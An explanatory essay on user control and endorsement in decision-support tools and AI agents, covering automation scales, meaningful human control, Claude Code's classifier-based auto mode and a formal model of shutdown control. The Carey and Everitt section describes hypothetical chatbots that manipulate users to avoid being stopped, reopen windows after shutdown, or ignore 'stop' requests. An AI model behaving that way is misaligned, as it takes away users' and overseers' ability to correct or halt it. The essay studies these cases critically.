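# User control in decision-support systems and the limits of human endorsement

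## What is an interactive decision-support system?

An interactive decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or proposes actions for a person who then decides. Examples include route planners and programs that mark suspicious patches on X-rays for a radiologist to examine. "Interactive" means that the person and the software take turns. The person changes a request or a limit, and the software returns new options, until the person decides.

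The idea of an interactive decision-support system dates from the 1960s. Power, in *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, identifies Michael Scott Morton's doctoral research at Harvard as the turning point. In 1966 Scott Morton had marketing and production managers plan the manufacture of laundry equipment using a screen and light pen linked by modem to two mainframe computers. The name followed in 1971. Some researchers then defined the systems by their components, others by how often people used them or how engineers developed them. Ginzberg and Stohr, in *Decision Support Systems*, objected in 1982 that these definitions ignored the decision itself. They proposed keeping the term for computer systems that support decisions where "it is not possible or not desirable" to automate the whole process.

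Those are two separate reasons for keeping a person involved, and better software weakens only the first, "not possible". The second, "not desirable", depends on who should answer for a choice and whose preferences it should reflect. For most of the history of these systems, nobody had to distinguish the two reasons, because the software could not have finished the job anyway.

### The decision cycle

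Gorry and Scott Morton's *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971) uses Herbert Simon's division of a decision into three phases. "Intelligence" is the search for conditions that call for a decision, "design" is working out possible courses of action, and "choice" is picking one. Gorry and Scott Morton asked whether a rule could handle each phase. In simple stock control, a rule can handle all three. When stock falls below a set point, the computer uses a formula to calculate the quantity needed and orders it. Where the hard part is noticing the problem, they suggested that person and computer search together and that the computer do the rest. Where no phase follows a rule, the computer can only supply data and useful ways of displaying it. Their scheme puts the person wherever judgement is needed, which might be at the beginning, so the now familiar arrangement in which software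 does everything and a person approves the result is only one possibility.

Simon's phases end with choosing an action and do not include carrying it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) listed four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a greater or lesser degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Checking the result completes a cycle of five steps: gather, propose, decide, act and check. The findings from each check are used in the next round of gathering.

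Suppose a traveller has to be in Lisbon by noon on a Thursday and wants to spend no more than £250. A trip-booking assistant could work in three ways. The first version ranks flights and leaves the traveller to choose and book one. The second picks a flight, adds it to the basket and asks before paying. The third books the trip and reports what it has done.

| Step | Ranks flights | Fills the basket and asks | Books and reports |
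|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Software | Software | Software |
| Propose | Software lists flights in order | Software picks one flight | Software picks one flight |
| Decide | Traveller chooses from the list | Traveller says yes or no | Software, within the traveller's limits |
| Act | Traveller books | Software pays after a yes | Software pays |
| Check | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller, from the report |

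A person can intervene at any of the five steps, including those the table assigns to software. While the assistant gathers information, the traveller can name a second airport or rule out an airline. When it proposes options, they can have it sort by arrival time instead of price, ask what it left out, or refuse every option. They can stop a booking partway through if the design has a stop button. Afterwards, they can compare the confirmation with what they wanted and cancel if the fare allows it.

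The versions also differ in what the traveller sees. With a ranked list, the traveller chooses only among flights that the software found, and is unlikely to see one on the fourth page. With a filled basket, the traveller accepts or rejects a single flight and no longer sees the alternatives. With the version that books and reports, the traveller sets limits beforehand and reads a report afterwards.

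Simon described decisions as "wheels within wheels" because each phase of a decision contains smaller decisions with phases of their own. Booking the Lisbon trip can be counted as one decision or as a dozen, including the seat, the suitcase, the insurance, the payment card and whether to give the airline a phone number. An assistant could ask the user about each of these separately or ask for a single approval that covers them all. The number of actions the user has to approve therefore depends a good deal on how the designer divides up the task.

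### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers say a human is *in the loop* when nothing happens without them, and *on the loop* when the software acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. The assistant that fills the basket keeps the traveller in the loop. Per-action approval keeps a person in the loop at every step of a task, because the tool stops before each action and waits for the person to allow or deny it.

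The assistant that books and reports puts the traveller on the loop only while they can still change the outcome. If the report arrives after the software has paid for a non-refundable ticket, the traveller can no longer intervene. In debates about autonomous weapons, which commonly use the same vocabulary, a system that runs with no human action at all has the human *out of the loop*. A late report leaves the traveller close to that position, even if the product's description says otherwise.

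A person in the loop may still contribute little. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The traveller shows this bias when they take the top-ranked flight although their own calendar shows that it lands too late. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about the company's programming agent, says that people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

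Both problems fit a warning from Parasuraman and colleagues that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. The traveller who used to search for flights now inspects an automated search, and may be worse at inspecting than at searching.

### The debate of 1997

In the 1990s, people were already publicly debating whether users should operate software themselves or hand tasks over to it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents their debates on the question at two user-interface conferences.

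Ben Shneiderman, who headed the human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland, defended "direct manipulation". He had coined the term in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, take quick, reversible steps, and see the effect within a tenth of a second. One of his examples, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. Users dragged sliders to filter the films, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 were left.

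A second example, more important to the argument, was a display of 4,700 young offenders for Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice. It plotted age against the number of days until staff decided on a treatment plan. Staff were supposed to decide within 25 days, and the display showed far more late cases than the department had expected. It also showed some odd yellow lines, which the researchers took for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found drug arrests from a single county, all with the same charge and all handled together. Nobody had thought to ask about such a pattern, and Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person notices at a glance.

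Shneiderman's examples reflect his argument that people who can see the whole system and steer it feel in control, and can therefore be responsible for what they decide. He thought talk of "intelligent" agents undermined both control and responsibility, because it led designers to neglect the interface and encouraged the press to treat the computer as responsible.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, based her case for software agents on information overload. Twenty years earlier, a computer held what its user had put there, and those contents didn't change on their own. By 1997, people were using browsers to view a constantly changing network, many of them had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. "There is a point where a person has to delegate," Maes said. Her model was the travel agent, who can buy a ticket for a client because he knows the client's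 preferences. A software agent would likewise learn a user's habits, take the initiative and keep running while the user did something else.

Her laboratory had several such agents. Letizia read ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out those that matched the user's interests. Kasbah bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to sell a CD within two months, start at $12, go no lower than $9, and keep the price high until near the deadline. These instructions are an early example of a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance about a whole class of actions. The student set the terms for every offer without having to approve each one.

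Maes accepted that delegation gives up some control. She compared it to leaving a car with a mechanic. The owner does not know exactly how the mechanic will do the repair, and does not mind as long as the job is more or less satisfactory and saves time. The comparison works best where the customer can judge the result without having followed the work. Customers can mostly do this with an airline ticket, because the date, price and airport are printed on it, but they often cannot with a large change to a company's software.

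Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the title of their debate suggests, and Shneiderman remarked that her last slide might have been his own. Maes insisted that agents complement direct manipulation and do not replace it, because users still need a good interface and must be able to bypass the agent. She could imagine FilmFinder with an agent that highlighted promising areas of the display. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", much as a driver turns the key and lets the engine adjust its own settings, so long as what the user sees stays predictable. Both held that users must understand what an agent does and be able to control it, and Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for the agents that act for them.

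Shneiderman and Maes still disagreed partly because they had different cases in mind. Maes pointed out that Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with orderly data, while hers were amateurs on a disorderly web. The consequences of mistakes mattered too. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman answered that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped them. Maes answered that she had kept to applications where errors do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right, and a wrong web page is "not a big deal". Even Kasbah put only a few dollars at risk. Her case for delegation at the time relied on that restriction.

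In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) built two assistants for a spreadsheet and a design program and had 20 people use both. One carried out the whole task from a typed request. The other automated only the trivial or repetitive steps, guided the user through the rest with pictures, and let the user correct how it had interpreted the request before it ran anything. The guided assistant did better on user control, usefulness and learning, and people completed more tasks with it and worked more accurately. The fully automatic one saved time on simpler visual tasks.

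The study was small, though, and the researchers let the automatic assistant make occasional mistakes, to match the products of the day. When asked to colour the values above 40 in one column, it might colour the entire sheet. So the result is good evidence that a chance to step in before the tool acts is worth having when the tool often misinterprets requests, but weaker evidence for tools that rarely do.

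### From suggesting to acting

In 2025 and 2026, many programs that had made suggestions became agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as email, files or payments. Maes's restriction to tasks where errors do little harm no longer held. An agent that can run commands on a company's computers can also delete rows from the company's live database.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at first asked for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. A one-sentence request, such as fixing a failed test, can require many such actions, each with its own prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), these prompts often interrupted developers who were busy with something else. A developer could face dozens of security decisions in a day, or even hundreds, and developers approved nearly all of the prompts.

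Many users had already moved themselves from in the loop to on the loop. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of a study by Anthropic, describes experienced users who no longer approve each step but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. In the longest sessions, the agent worked for more than forty minutes without supervision.

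In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default to match. New sessions on its individual and team plans now run in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a program called a classifier reviews each proposed action in the user's place and allows or blocks it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps, whose users may not be programmers. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

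## What does "user control" mean?

A developer who runs Claude Code in auto mode can still set the task, interrupt the agent and read what it has done, but no longer approves each command. Whether the developer controls the agent depends on the definition of control. Interface designers, engineers, philosophers and AI safety researchers have proposed different ones. Some cover only what a tool lets people do, while more demanding ones also cover what people know and whether the tool has influenced their instructions.

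### Visible objects and reversible steps

Direct manipulation, the style of interface that Shneiderman defended in 1997, implies that people control software when its objects are visible, their own actions are small and reversible, and the effects are immediate. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) turned these conditions into design rules and added progress indicators and reports of completion. One of his examples is a lift, where the button lights up to show that the request has been registered, a display shows the current floor, and a tone sounds on arrival. Passengers don't know how the software divides calls among several lifts, and they don't need to know.

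By this definition, the assistant that ranks flights gives the traveller a lot of control. Lowering the price limit shortens the list immediately, and raising it again brings the flights back. The assistant that fills the basket shows a single flight, which the traveller can remove. The assistant that books and reports may send a clear confirmation, but a non-refundable fare makes the booking irreversible.

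The definition fits less well where software infers what people want. In *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*, Eiband, Völkel and colleagues (2020) note that such software violates two established principles of usability, easy error correction and predictable output. Suppose the assistant has learned from past trips that the traveller likes morning flights. Its list may change from one week to the next, and the screen has no object labelled "likes mornings" to move or delete. Eiband and colleagues collected 45,448 reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant, extracted the complaints about automated decisions, and put them to 286 people in a survey. They concluded that designers should give users more control and explain results rather than inner workings.

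### Controls over recommendations

Recommender systems suggest films, products or news. Jugovac and Jannach (2017) observed in *Interacting with Recommenders* that in many of these systems people can only pick an item from the list, while the software estimates their preferences from their behaviour. Someone who buys a gift may then get recommendations that suit the recipient. In *User Control in Recommender Systems*, Jannach, Naveed and Jugovac (2017) therefore treated user control as a remedy for wrong or outdated assumptions. People should be able to state their preferences or give feedback on the results.

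In *Designing and Evaluating an Educational Recommender System*, Ain, Chatti and colleagues sort these controls by the part of the system they affect: the input (the user's profile), the process (the algorithm) or the output (the recommendations). The traveller could change the input by telling the assistant that last month's business-class ticket was for a colleague, the process by making arrival time count for more than price, and the output by sorting the flights or deleting some.

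Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, instead divide the controls into those available while the software collects preferences and those available once it presents results. They warn that letting people choose the algorithm offers the most control in one sense, but also carries the highest risk of overwhelming them. In a study on the film site MovieLens, users could switch among four algorithms and saw their recommendations change at once, but received no explanation of how the algorithms worked.

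Users may also leave an available control unused. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes describe a survey about an Amazon page that explains recommendations and lets customers stop a past purchase from influencing them. More than 90% of participants knew that they could influence their recommendations, but only 20% knew about the page and about 8% had used it. About three quarters found the option clear or could guess what it meant, so difficulty understanding it was not the reason. When the researchers asked a second group why they would not use it, about a quarter said it was too much effort. Another quarter feared consequences such as irreversible changes to their profile.

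Using a control does not guarantee the intended effect either. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) cites a study in which people could set how varied their feed was, but the variety they perceived did not correlate with the actual variety. In the study by Ain and colleagues, 30 users tried a system with controls at all three points, and those who reported more control also reported more trust and satisfaction. This is evidence about perceived control, which can differ from actual control.

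### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have more often asked how much the computer does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this approach to Sheridan and Verplank, who published a ten-level scale in 1978 for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded the scale in 2000. The table paraphrases the later version and applies it to the Lisbon trip.

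| Level | What the computer does | The Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Traveller searches and books alone |
| 2 | Offers every option | Lists all flights |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists the best five |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends one flight |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Fills the basket and pays after a yes |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Books in ten minutes unless the traveller refuses |
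| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Books and reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Books, and shows the ticket on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Books, and reports only what it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Books and changes trips regardless of the traveller |

The scale mixes influence over a choice with information about it. Up to level 7, the person gradually loses influence, and from level 7 to level 9 they lose information about a choice the computer has already made. The scale also leaves out who set the £250 limit and what happens after the choice. A traveller at level 7 whose airline refunds any ticket within a day has more power in practice than one at level 6 with a ten-second veto.

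Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this by rating their four functions separately. All three assistants then score high on acquiring information but differ in how far they select and carry out an action. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) instead divides authority into performing a task, breaking it into parts, starting it and changing the terms of the collaboration. An assistant that finds a meeting in the traveller's calendar and begins looking for flights unasked has the authority to start a task, even if it needs the traveller's approval before paying. It could still receive the same ratings on the four functions as an assistant that waits for a request.

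Shneiderman quotes a remark from 2000 in which Sheridan said he was surprised at how seriously people took the published levels. The car industry nevertheless adopted a similar six-level scale for self-driving vehicles.

### Can control and automation both be high?

Shneiderman objects that these ladders treat every gain in automation as a loss of control. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, so that a design can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, focuses, sets the aperture and compensates for a shaking hand, but the person still frames the picture, sees it before taking it, and can touch the screen to move the focus.

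Shneiderman worked the idea out in most detail for devices that give patients pain relief. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount and is low on both automation and control. A machine that picks doses using the time of day and body sensors is high only on automation, and its sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that lets patients dose themselves is high only on control, even with a lock that blocks another dose for six to ten minutes and a cap on the total over a few hours. In the version he recommends, patients still squeeze a trigger, but software chooses a suitable dose, patients can find out why the limits exist, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of devices.

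Designers can also automate too much or give users too much control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review that presents the framework, calls these over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's example of over-automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manual did not mention an automatic system that pilots might need to override. To prevent over-control, aircraft let pilots reverse the engines' thrust only when a landing-gear sensor indicates that the plane is on the ground.

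In the pain-relief example, patients with a plain trigger decide when to take the drug and, within the cap, how much. With the recommended device, they decide when to ask, and software decides how much they get. They may have gained control over their pain, but they have lost some control over the dose. Similarly, the person using the camera controls the framing while the software controls the aperture. User control and automation can both be high partly because they apply to different decisions. For a single decision, such as which flight to buy, giving the software a larger role still tends to reduce the traveller's. A Google design guidebook that Shneiderman criticises describes roughly this trade-off as "an essential balance between automation and user control".

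Shneiderman's best reply is that users can override the system. Someone who can touch the screen to refocus has delegated the focus without giving up control of it. But an override works only if the person notices the mistake in time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader could react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman thinks high automation with little human control is right for airbags and pacemakers, so his claim covers many tasks but not all. He also grants that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act, and that researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and autonomy. Until they do, a company can place its product more or less where it likes on the chart.

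Even without a measure, the second axis is useful for describing the assistant that books and reports. The assistant is highly automated in any case, but the traveller's control depends on how precisely they can set limits, whether they can follow the search while it runs, and whether they can cancel for free.

### What role does the user have?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) returns to a single scale but bases it on the user's role. It defines autonomy as how far an agent's design allows it to work without the user, regardless of how capable the agent is. A very capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and an agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

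"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" describes five roles a user can have when asking an agent for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. At level 1, the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises documents. At level 2, the user is a *collaborator*, who works with the agent from a plan the user can edit and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the user is a *consultant*, who can comment, request changes or pause the work but may be unable to take over. At level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs a password or permission for a consequential step. At level 5, the user is an *observer*, who can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

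On Feng and colleagues' scale, the traveller is an operator with the assistant that ranks flights, an approver with the one that fills the basket, and close to an observer with the one that books and reports. This puts the basket assistant second from the top, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's older scale puts it in the middle. The placements differ because the older scale gives weight to the traveller's power to say no, while Feng and colleagues consider that a traveller who only says yes or no has already handed over the planning.

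An agent can ask for approval at either end of the scale of user control. An operator approves a suggestion that fits into the operator's own plan, whereas an approver signs off on a step in the agent's plan. Counting approval requests would miss this difference.

The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists this scale beside others that rate an agent's performance or role. On one of those, the "consultant" is an AI system that contributes only when a person calls on it, while for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the human and the agent leads. They also propose a test for assigning levels. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human help in stages until the agent reaches a set success rate, and the help it needed determines the level. But the help an agent needs is hard to separate from its capability, which they wanted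 to keep apart from autonomy.

### Human reasons and human responsibility

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which Calvert (2025) sets out in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to human reasons and intentions. *Tracing* requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands the system, can control it and is morally responsible for what it does. Neither condition requires anyone to be operating the system when it acts.

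Judging control by tracking can reverse the conclusions drawn from the earlier definitions. The traveller asked to arrive by noon on Thursday because of a meeting. Suppose the meeting moves to Friday, and the assistant has access to the calendar but books Thursday anyway. It has followed the instruction but failed to respond to the reason behind it. The assistant that ranks flights also fails if its ranking depends on the commission each airline pays, because the traveller then makes every choice from a list based on the seller's reasons. An assistant that rebooked the flight when the meeting moved, without any input from the traveller, would do better on tracking than either of these.

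The conditions do not specify whose reasons count. Calvert distinguishes "proximal" reasons, such as those of a driver at the wheel, from "distal" ones, such as the values of the society that regulates the car. An employer's travel policy is also a distal reason. If the assistant obeys the policy and overrules the traveller, it may well be under human control without being under the traveller's control. Tracing does not require the responsible person to be the user either, and that person could be an engineer at the company that made the assistant. Meaningful human control is therefore broader than user control, and a tool can satisfy it while giving its user very little power.

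Critics have complained for years that the idea is too abstract to apply. Calvert reports several attempts to make it practical. In one, Amoroso and Tamburrini name three policies for weapons. Under "boxed autonomy" a person keeps the system within set limits, under "denied autonomy" a person controls every critical event, and under "supervised autonomy" people watch throughout and step in when necessary. Booking within a price limit is a mild case of boxed autonomy, and asking before payment is a mild case of denied autonomy.

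### Four conditions on the person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the people who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that assesses university applications. They assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they argue that an overseer is effective only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

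Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", which only seem to have an effect, like a broken stop button. A cancel button that sends a message nobody reads is also a pseudo-option. An unattractive option is still a real one, so the traveller has a real option to cancel the Lisbon flight even if it costs £60.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what each possible intervention would do, to achieve one's aims. It doesn't require perfect knowledge. The traveller lacks epistemic access if the basket shows the fare but not that the fare excludes a suitcase.

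Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep or the job itself can take it away. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, Sterz and colleagues consider the oversight ineffective and do not blame the individual.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions could have power, knowledge and self-control but use them to disadvantage applicants of colour.

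In this account, power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and each comes in degrees. These conditions, described for overseers, also apply well to ordinary users. They explain why the same approve button can give control to one person but not another, or to the same person at noon but not at two in the morning. The requirement of fitting intentions applies less well to users, because a traveller who deliberately picks an awful flight for the view is still in control of the booking. Intentions matter more when the tool affects other people, such as when a manager uses it to choose whom to interview.

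### A formal definition of control by stopping

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines control mathematically for cases where a person can tell an AI system to stop. Its example is a future chatbot that is rewarded in training for keeping people in conversation. The chatbot could undermine the user's control by shaping the conversation so that the user never asks to leave, or by opening a new window after the user has left.

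In Carey and Everitt's model, the system acts, the person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the system responds. *H* = 0 means the person asks the system to stop, and *S* = 0 means the system has actually stopped, along with any other programs it has started. *U* is the value of the outcome to the person, with zero as neutral, and *U*<sub>S=0</sub> is the value if the system stops. Carey and Everitt then set three requirements.

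- *Obedience*: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that someone makes the request, whatever would have happened otherwise. The system must then stop with certainty.
- *Vigilance*: whenever E[*U*] < E[*U*<sub>S=0</sub>], given what the person can observe, the person requests a stop. The system must act in such a way that the person remains vigilant, so it cannot use deception to avoid a shutdown.
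- *Caution*: E[*U*<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0. Stopping the system must not leave the person below the neutral level on average.

Caution is the least obvious requirement. A system could obey every request and hide nothing, yet make users so dependent on it that none would want to stop it. Suppose the Lisbon assistant cancels the traveller's existing flight before it has found a better one. It will still stop if told to, but the traveller would then have no flight.

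A system that meets all three requirements has an expected value of at least zero for the person. When stopping would be better, a vigilant person requests it and an obedient system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*<sub>S=0</sub>], and the right-hand side is at least zero because the system is cautious.

Carey and Everitt also distinguish being in control from getting a good result. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user requests, but also works out what the user values and ends the conversation whenever that would be better for the user. The results are good, but if the user changed their mind and simply wanted the chatbot to obey, the same behaviour would have a value of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Carey and Everitt call a system "non-obstructive" if it still does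 at least as well as a shutdown after the person's values and behaviour change. They prove that a system is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and keeps the person vigilant. An assistant that ignores "stop" because it correctly predicts that the traveller will be glad of the ticket fails this test.

The standard is very strict because it requires vigilance with certainty, which a person with little information can achieve only by stopping the system often. Checking vigilance and caution also requires knowing what the person values, and a system that already knew this would need instructions much less. Even "stop" can be hard to define, since switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. The mathematics is most useful for adding to the other definitions the condition that a stop button gives control only if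 the person can tell when to press it and can do so without causing serious harm.

### A working definition in five parts

User control is a person's power to set, steer, correct and stop what a tool does, with enough understanding to use that power. It has five parts, and a designer can provide each one separately:

- *Setting goals*: the person decides what the tool should achieve and within what limits, including whether it should start at all.
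- *Seeing*: the person can find out what the tool is doing, and what it has left out, early enough to act on it.
- *Vetoing*: the person can refuse a particular action before it happens.
- *Correcting*: the person can change a result, or the assumption behind it, and the tool continues from the new version.
- *Stopping*: the person can end the whole activity, including anything the tool has passed to other programs, at a cost they can bear.

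A pseudo-option does not count as any of these powers. The definition does not require good intentions or good results, because people can control a tool and still use it badly. It also describes a person's powers rather than their share in a particular decision, which needs a separate measure. Legal definitions of control also differ from this one.

| Part | Ranks flights | Fills the basket and asks | Books and reports |
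|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seeing | Several flights, before choosing | One flight, before payment | One flight, after payment |
| Vetoing | Yes, because only the traveller books | Yes, at payment | No |
| Correcting | Change the limits or the order | Empty the basket and ask again | Only if the fare allows changes |
| Stopping | At any time | Until payment | Until payment, if there is a stop button |

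Many tools offer some parts of user control without the others. The student who gave Kasbah a lowest price for a CD had set the goal but could not veto a particular sale within those terms. Amazon's customers can correct an assumption about their tastes but cannot veto the next recommendation before it appears. An observer in Feng and colleagues' scheme can only see what the system is doing and stop it. One part can sometimes make up for another. For example, a free cancellation period makes a missing veto less serious, but only if the traveller learns about the booking.

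In auto mode, the developer sets the goal and can watch or stop the work. The classifier usually decides on the developer's behalf whether to veto an action. How much the developer can correct depends on what the agent has changed. The developer can easily restore an edited file from a saved earlier version, but may be unable to recover rows deleted from a live database.

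## What would it mean to endorse every action?

User control is a set of powers that a person can have without using. A developer who can veto every command may still approve forty in a row without reading any, and so without endorsing them. A person endorses an action when they know what it is, are free to refuse it, and accept it as their own. Whether anyone could endorse everything a tool does depends first on how much endorsement requires.

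### Four conditions for endorsing an action

Medical ethics has dealt with a similar question for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that people consent to an action "under a certain description". A patient who agrees to a physician's touch as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose. Suppose a programming agent asks to run a script that "clears temporary files", and the script also deletes the only backup of a database. The developer who clicks "allow" has endorsed clearing temporary files, but the click lets the whole script run.

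To endorse an action, a person has to know what it is and what follows from it. Nobody can know every consequence, so endorsement needs a standard for how much knowledge is enough. The law has used three standards for how much a doctor must tell a patient: what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this patient would want to know given their own aims, however unusual. The last suits endorsement best, because the question is whether this person accepts the action. Suppose a user lets an assistant share a tax folder with an accountant, unaware that the folder also holds letters about an illness. If the user cares who reads those letters, they have not endorsed sharing them. Understanding each action separately may not be enough either. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that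 steps that are harmless on their own can together do what the user has forbidden.

Some philosophers would call this too demanding. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person does not understand everything the other side ought to disclose. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, goes further and denies that ignorance or false belief compromises autonomy at all. But a person can permit an action without endorsing it. A surgeon who explains an operation clearly to a patient who doesn't listen may do nothing wrong by relying on the signature, and a software company may likewise be entitled to act on a click. The user who later finds out about the medical letters can still truthfully say that they never meant to agree to them.

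The person also needs time to judge. A request to accept a supplier's contract within sixty seconds may include all forty pages, but nobody can read them that quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists time among the things reviewers need, along with information, competence and a practical ability to refuse. The time needed depends partly on competence. An experienced programmer may need ten seconds to see that a command is harmless, while someone who has never used a command line might not be able to tell in an hour. Disabling the approve button for five seconds therefore does not guarantee that any particular person has enough time.

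A person with plenty of time may still have nothing to judge by except the tool's own account. Suppose the trip-booking assistant has misread a date and writes, "This flight arrives in good time for your meeting." The traveller reads this carefully and approves. The assistant would have written the same sentence if it had read the date correctly, so careful reading could not reveal the mistake. The traveller needs a source that could contradict the assistant, such as the airline's own page or their calendar. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues show reviewers the exact file and recipient as recorded by a separate monitor, instead of the agent's description. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) goes further, recommending that approvers be able to inspect evidence and objections, request further checks and genuinely override a recommendation, because otherwise the checkpoint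 "risks becoming ceremonial".

The remaining condition is that the person can refuse without consequences they cannot bear. Bad consequences count most against an endorsement when the tool, or whoever deployed it, created them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rich patient whose only alternative to a very unpleasant drug is death, yet she can clearly still consent to taking it. One explanation is that consent fails when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as "your money or your life" does. Similarly, if a storm has cancelled every other flight to Lisbon, a traveller can still happily endorse taking the only one left. By contrast, suppose an agent moving a company's files to a new server asks halfway through whether to continue. Saying no would leave half the files in each place. The agent's earlier steps created that problem, so a yes at this point is poor evidence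 that anyone wanted the move. An employer who blames staff for every delay also makes it harder for them to refuse, even if the software works perfectly.

People can meet each condition to different degrees, and how strictly the conditions apply should depend on the stakes. US federal rules waive the information requirement for some minimal-risk medical studies. The conditions can be even looser for an assistant that saves a draft email.

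### Actual, standing and hypothetical endorsement

An action has *actual endorsement* if the person accepts that specific action at the time. It has *standing endorsement* if the person has accepted a rule or plan that covers it, and *hypothetical endorsement* if they would approve it on reflection but nobody has asked them.

Simon observed that decisions contain smaller decisions, so a person can't actually endorse every one. A click on "pay £212" also covers passing a fraud check, and the smallest steps consist of a processor moving data from one place to another, which nobody could sensibly approve. Approving "every action" therefore differs from accepting a standing rule partly in how much each approval covers and when it is given.

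The student who told Kasbah to sell a CD for at least $9 had already endorsed a sale at $9.50. Bioethicists tend to dislike the broadest form of advance endorsement, in which a patient lets the doctor do whatever the doctor thinks appropriate. Since 2018, though, US federal rules have let people who donate blood in one medical trial authorise its use in any future trial. Advance endorsement is easier to accept when the person can withdraw it, as with "decide for me unless I ask to decide again".

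Standing endorsement must meet the same four conditions, applied to the rule instead of the action. The hard part is knowing what the rule covers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a single high-level task may set off cascades of smaller actions involving several services and other AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, a rule that lets the assistant send email from the traveller's account also permits a message to a former employer. If the traveller made the rule to let the assistant confirm hotels, they have not endorsed that message.

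Hypothetical endorsement is the strangest of the three. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors give it to her because she would agree if she were awake. One objection to this justification is that consent has no effect unless someone actually gives it, just as a thirsty person gains nothing from water that would have been there in other circumstances. Another is that her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. She would agree because she wants to live, and that already seems a good enough reason to treat her.

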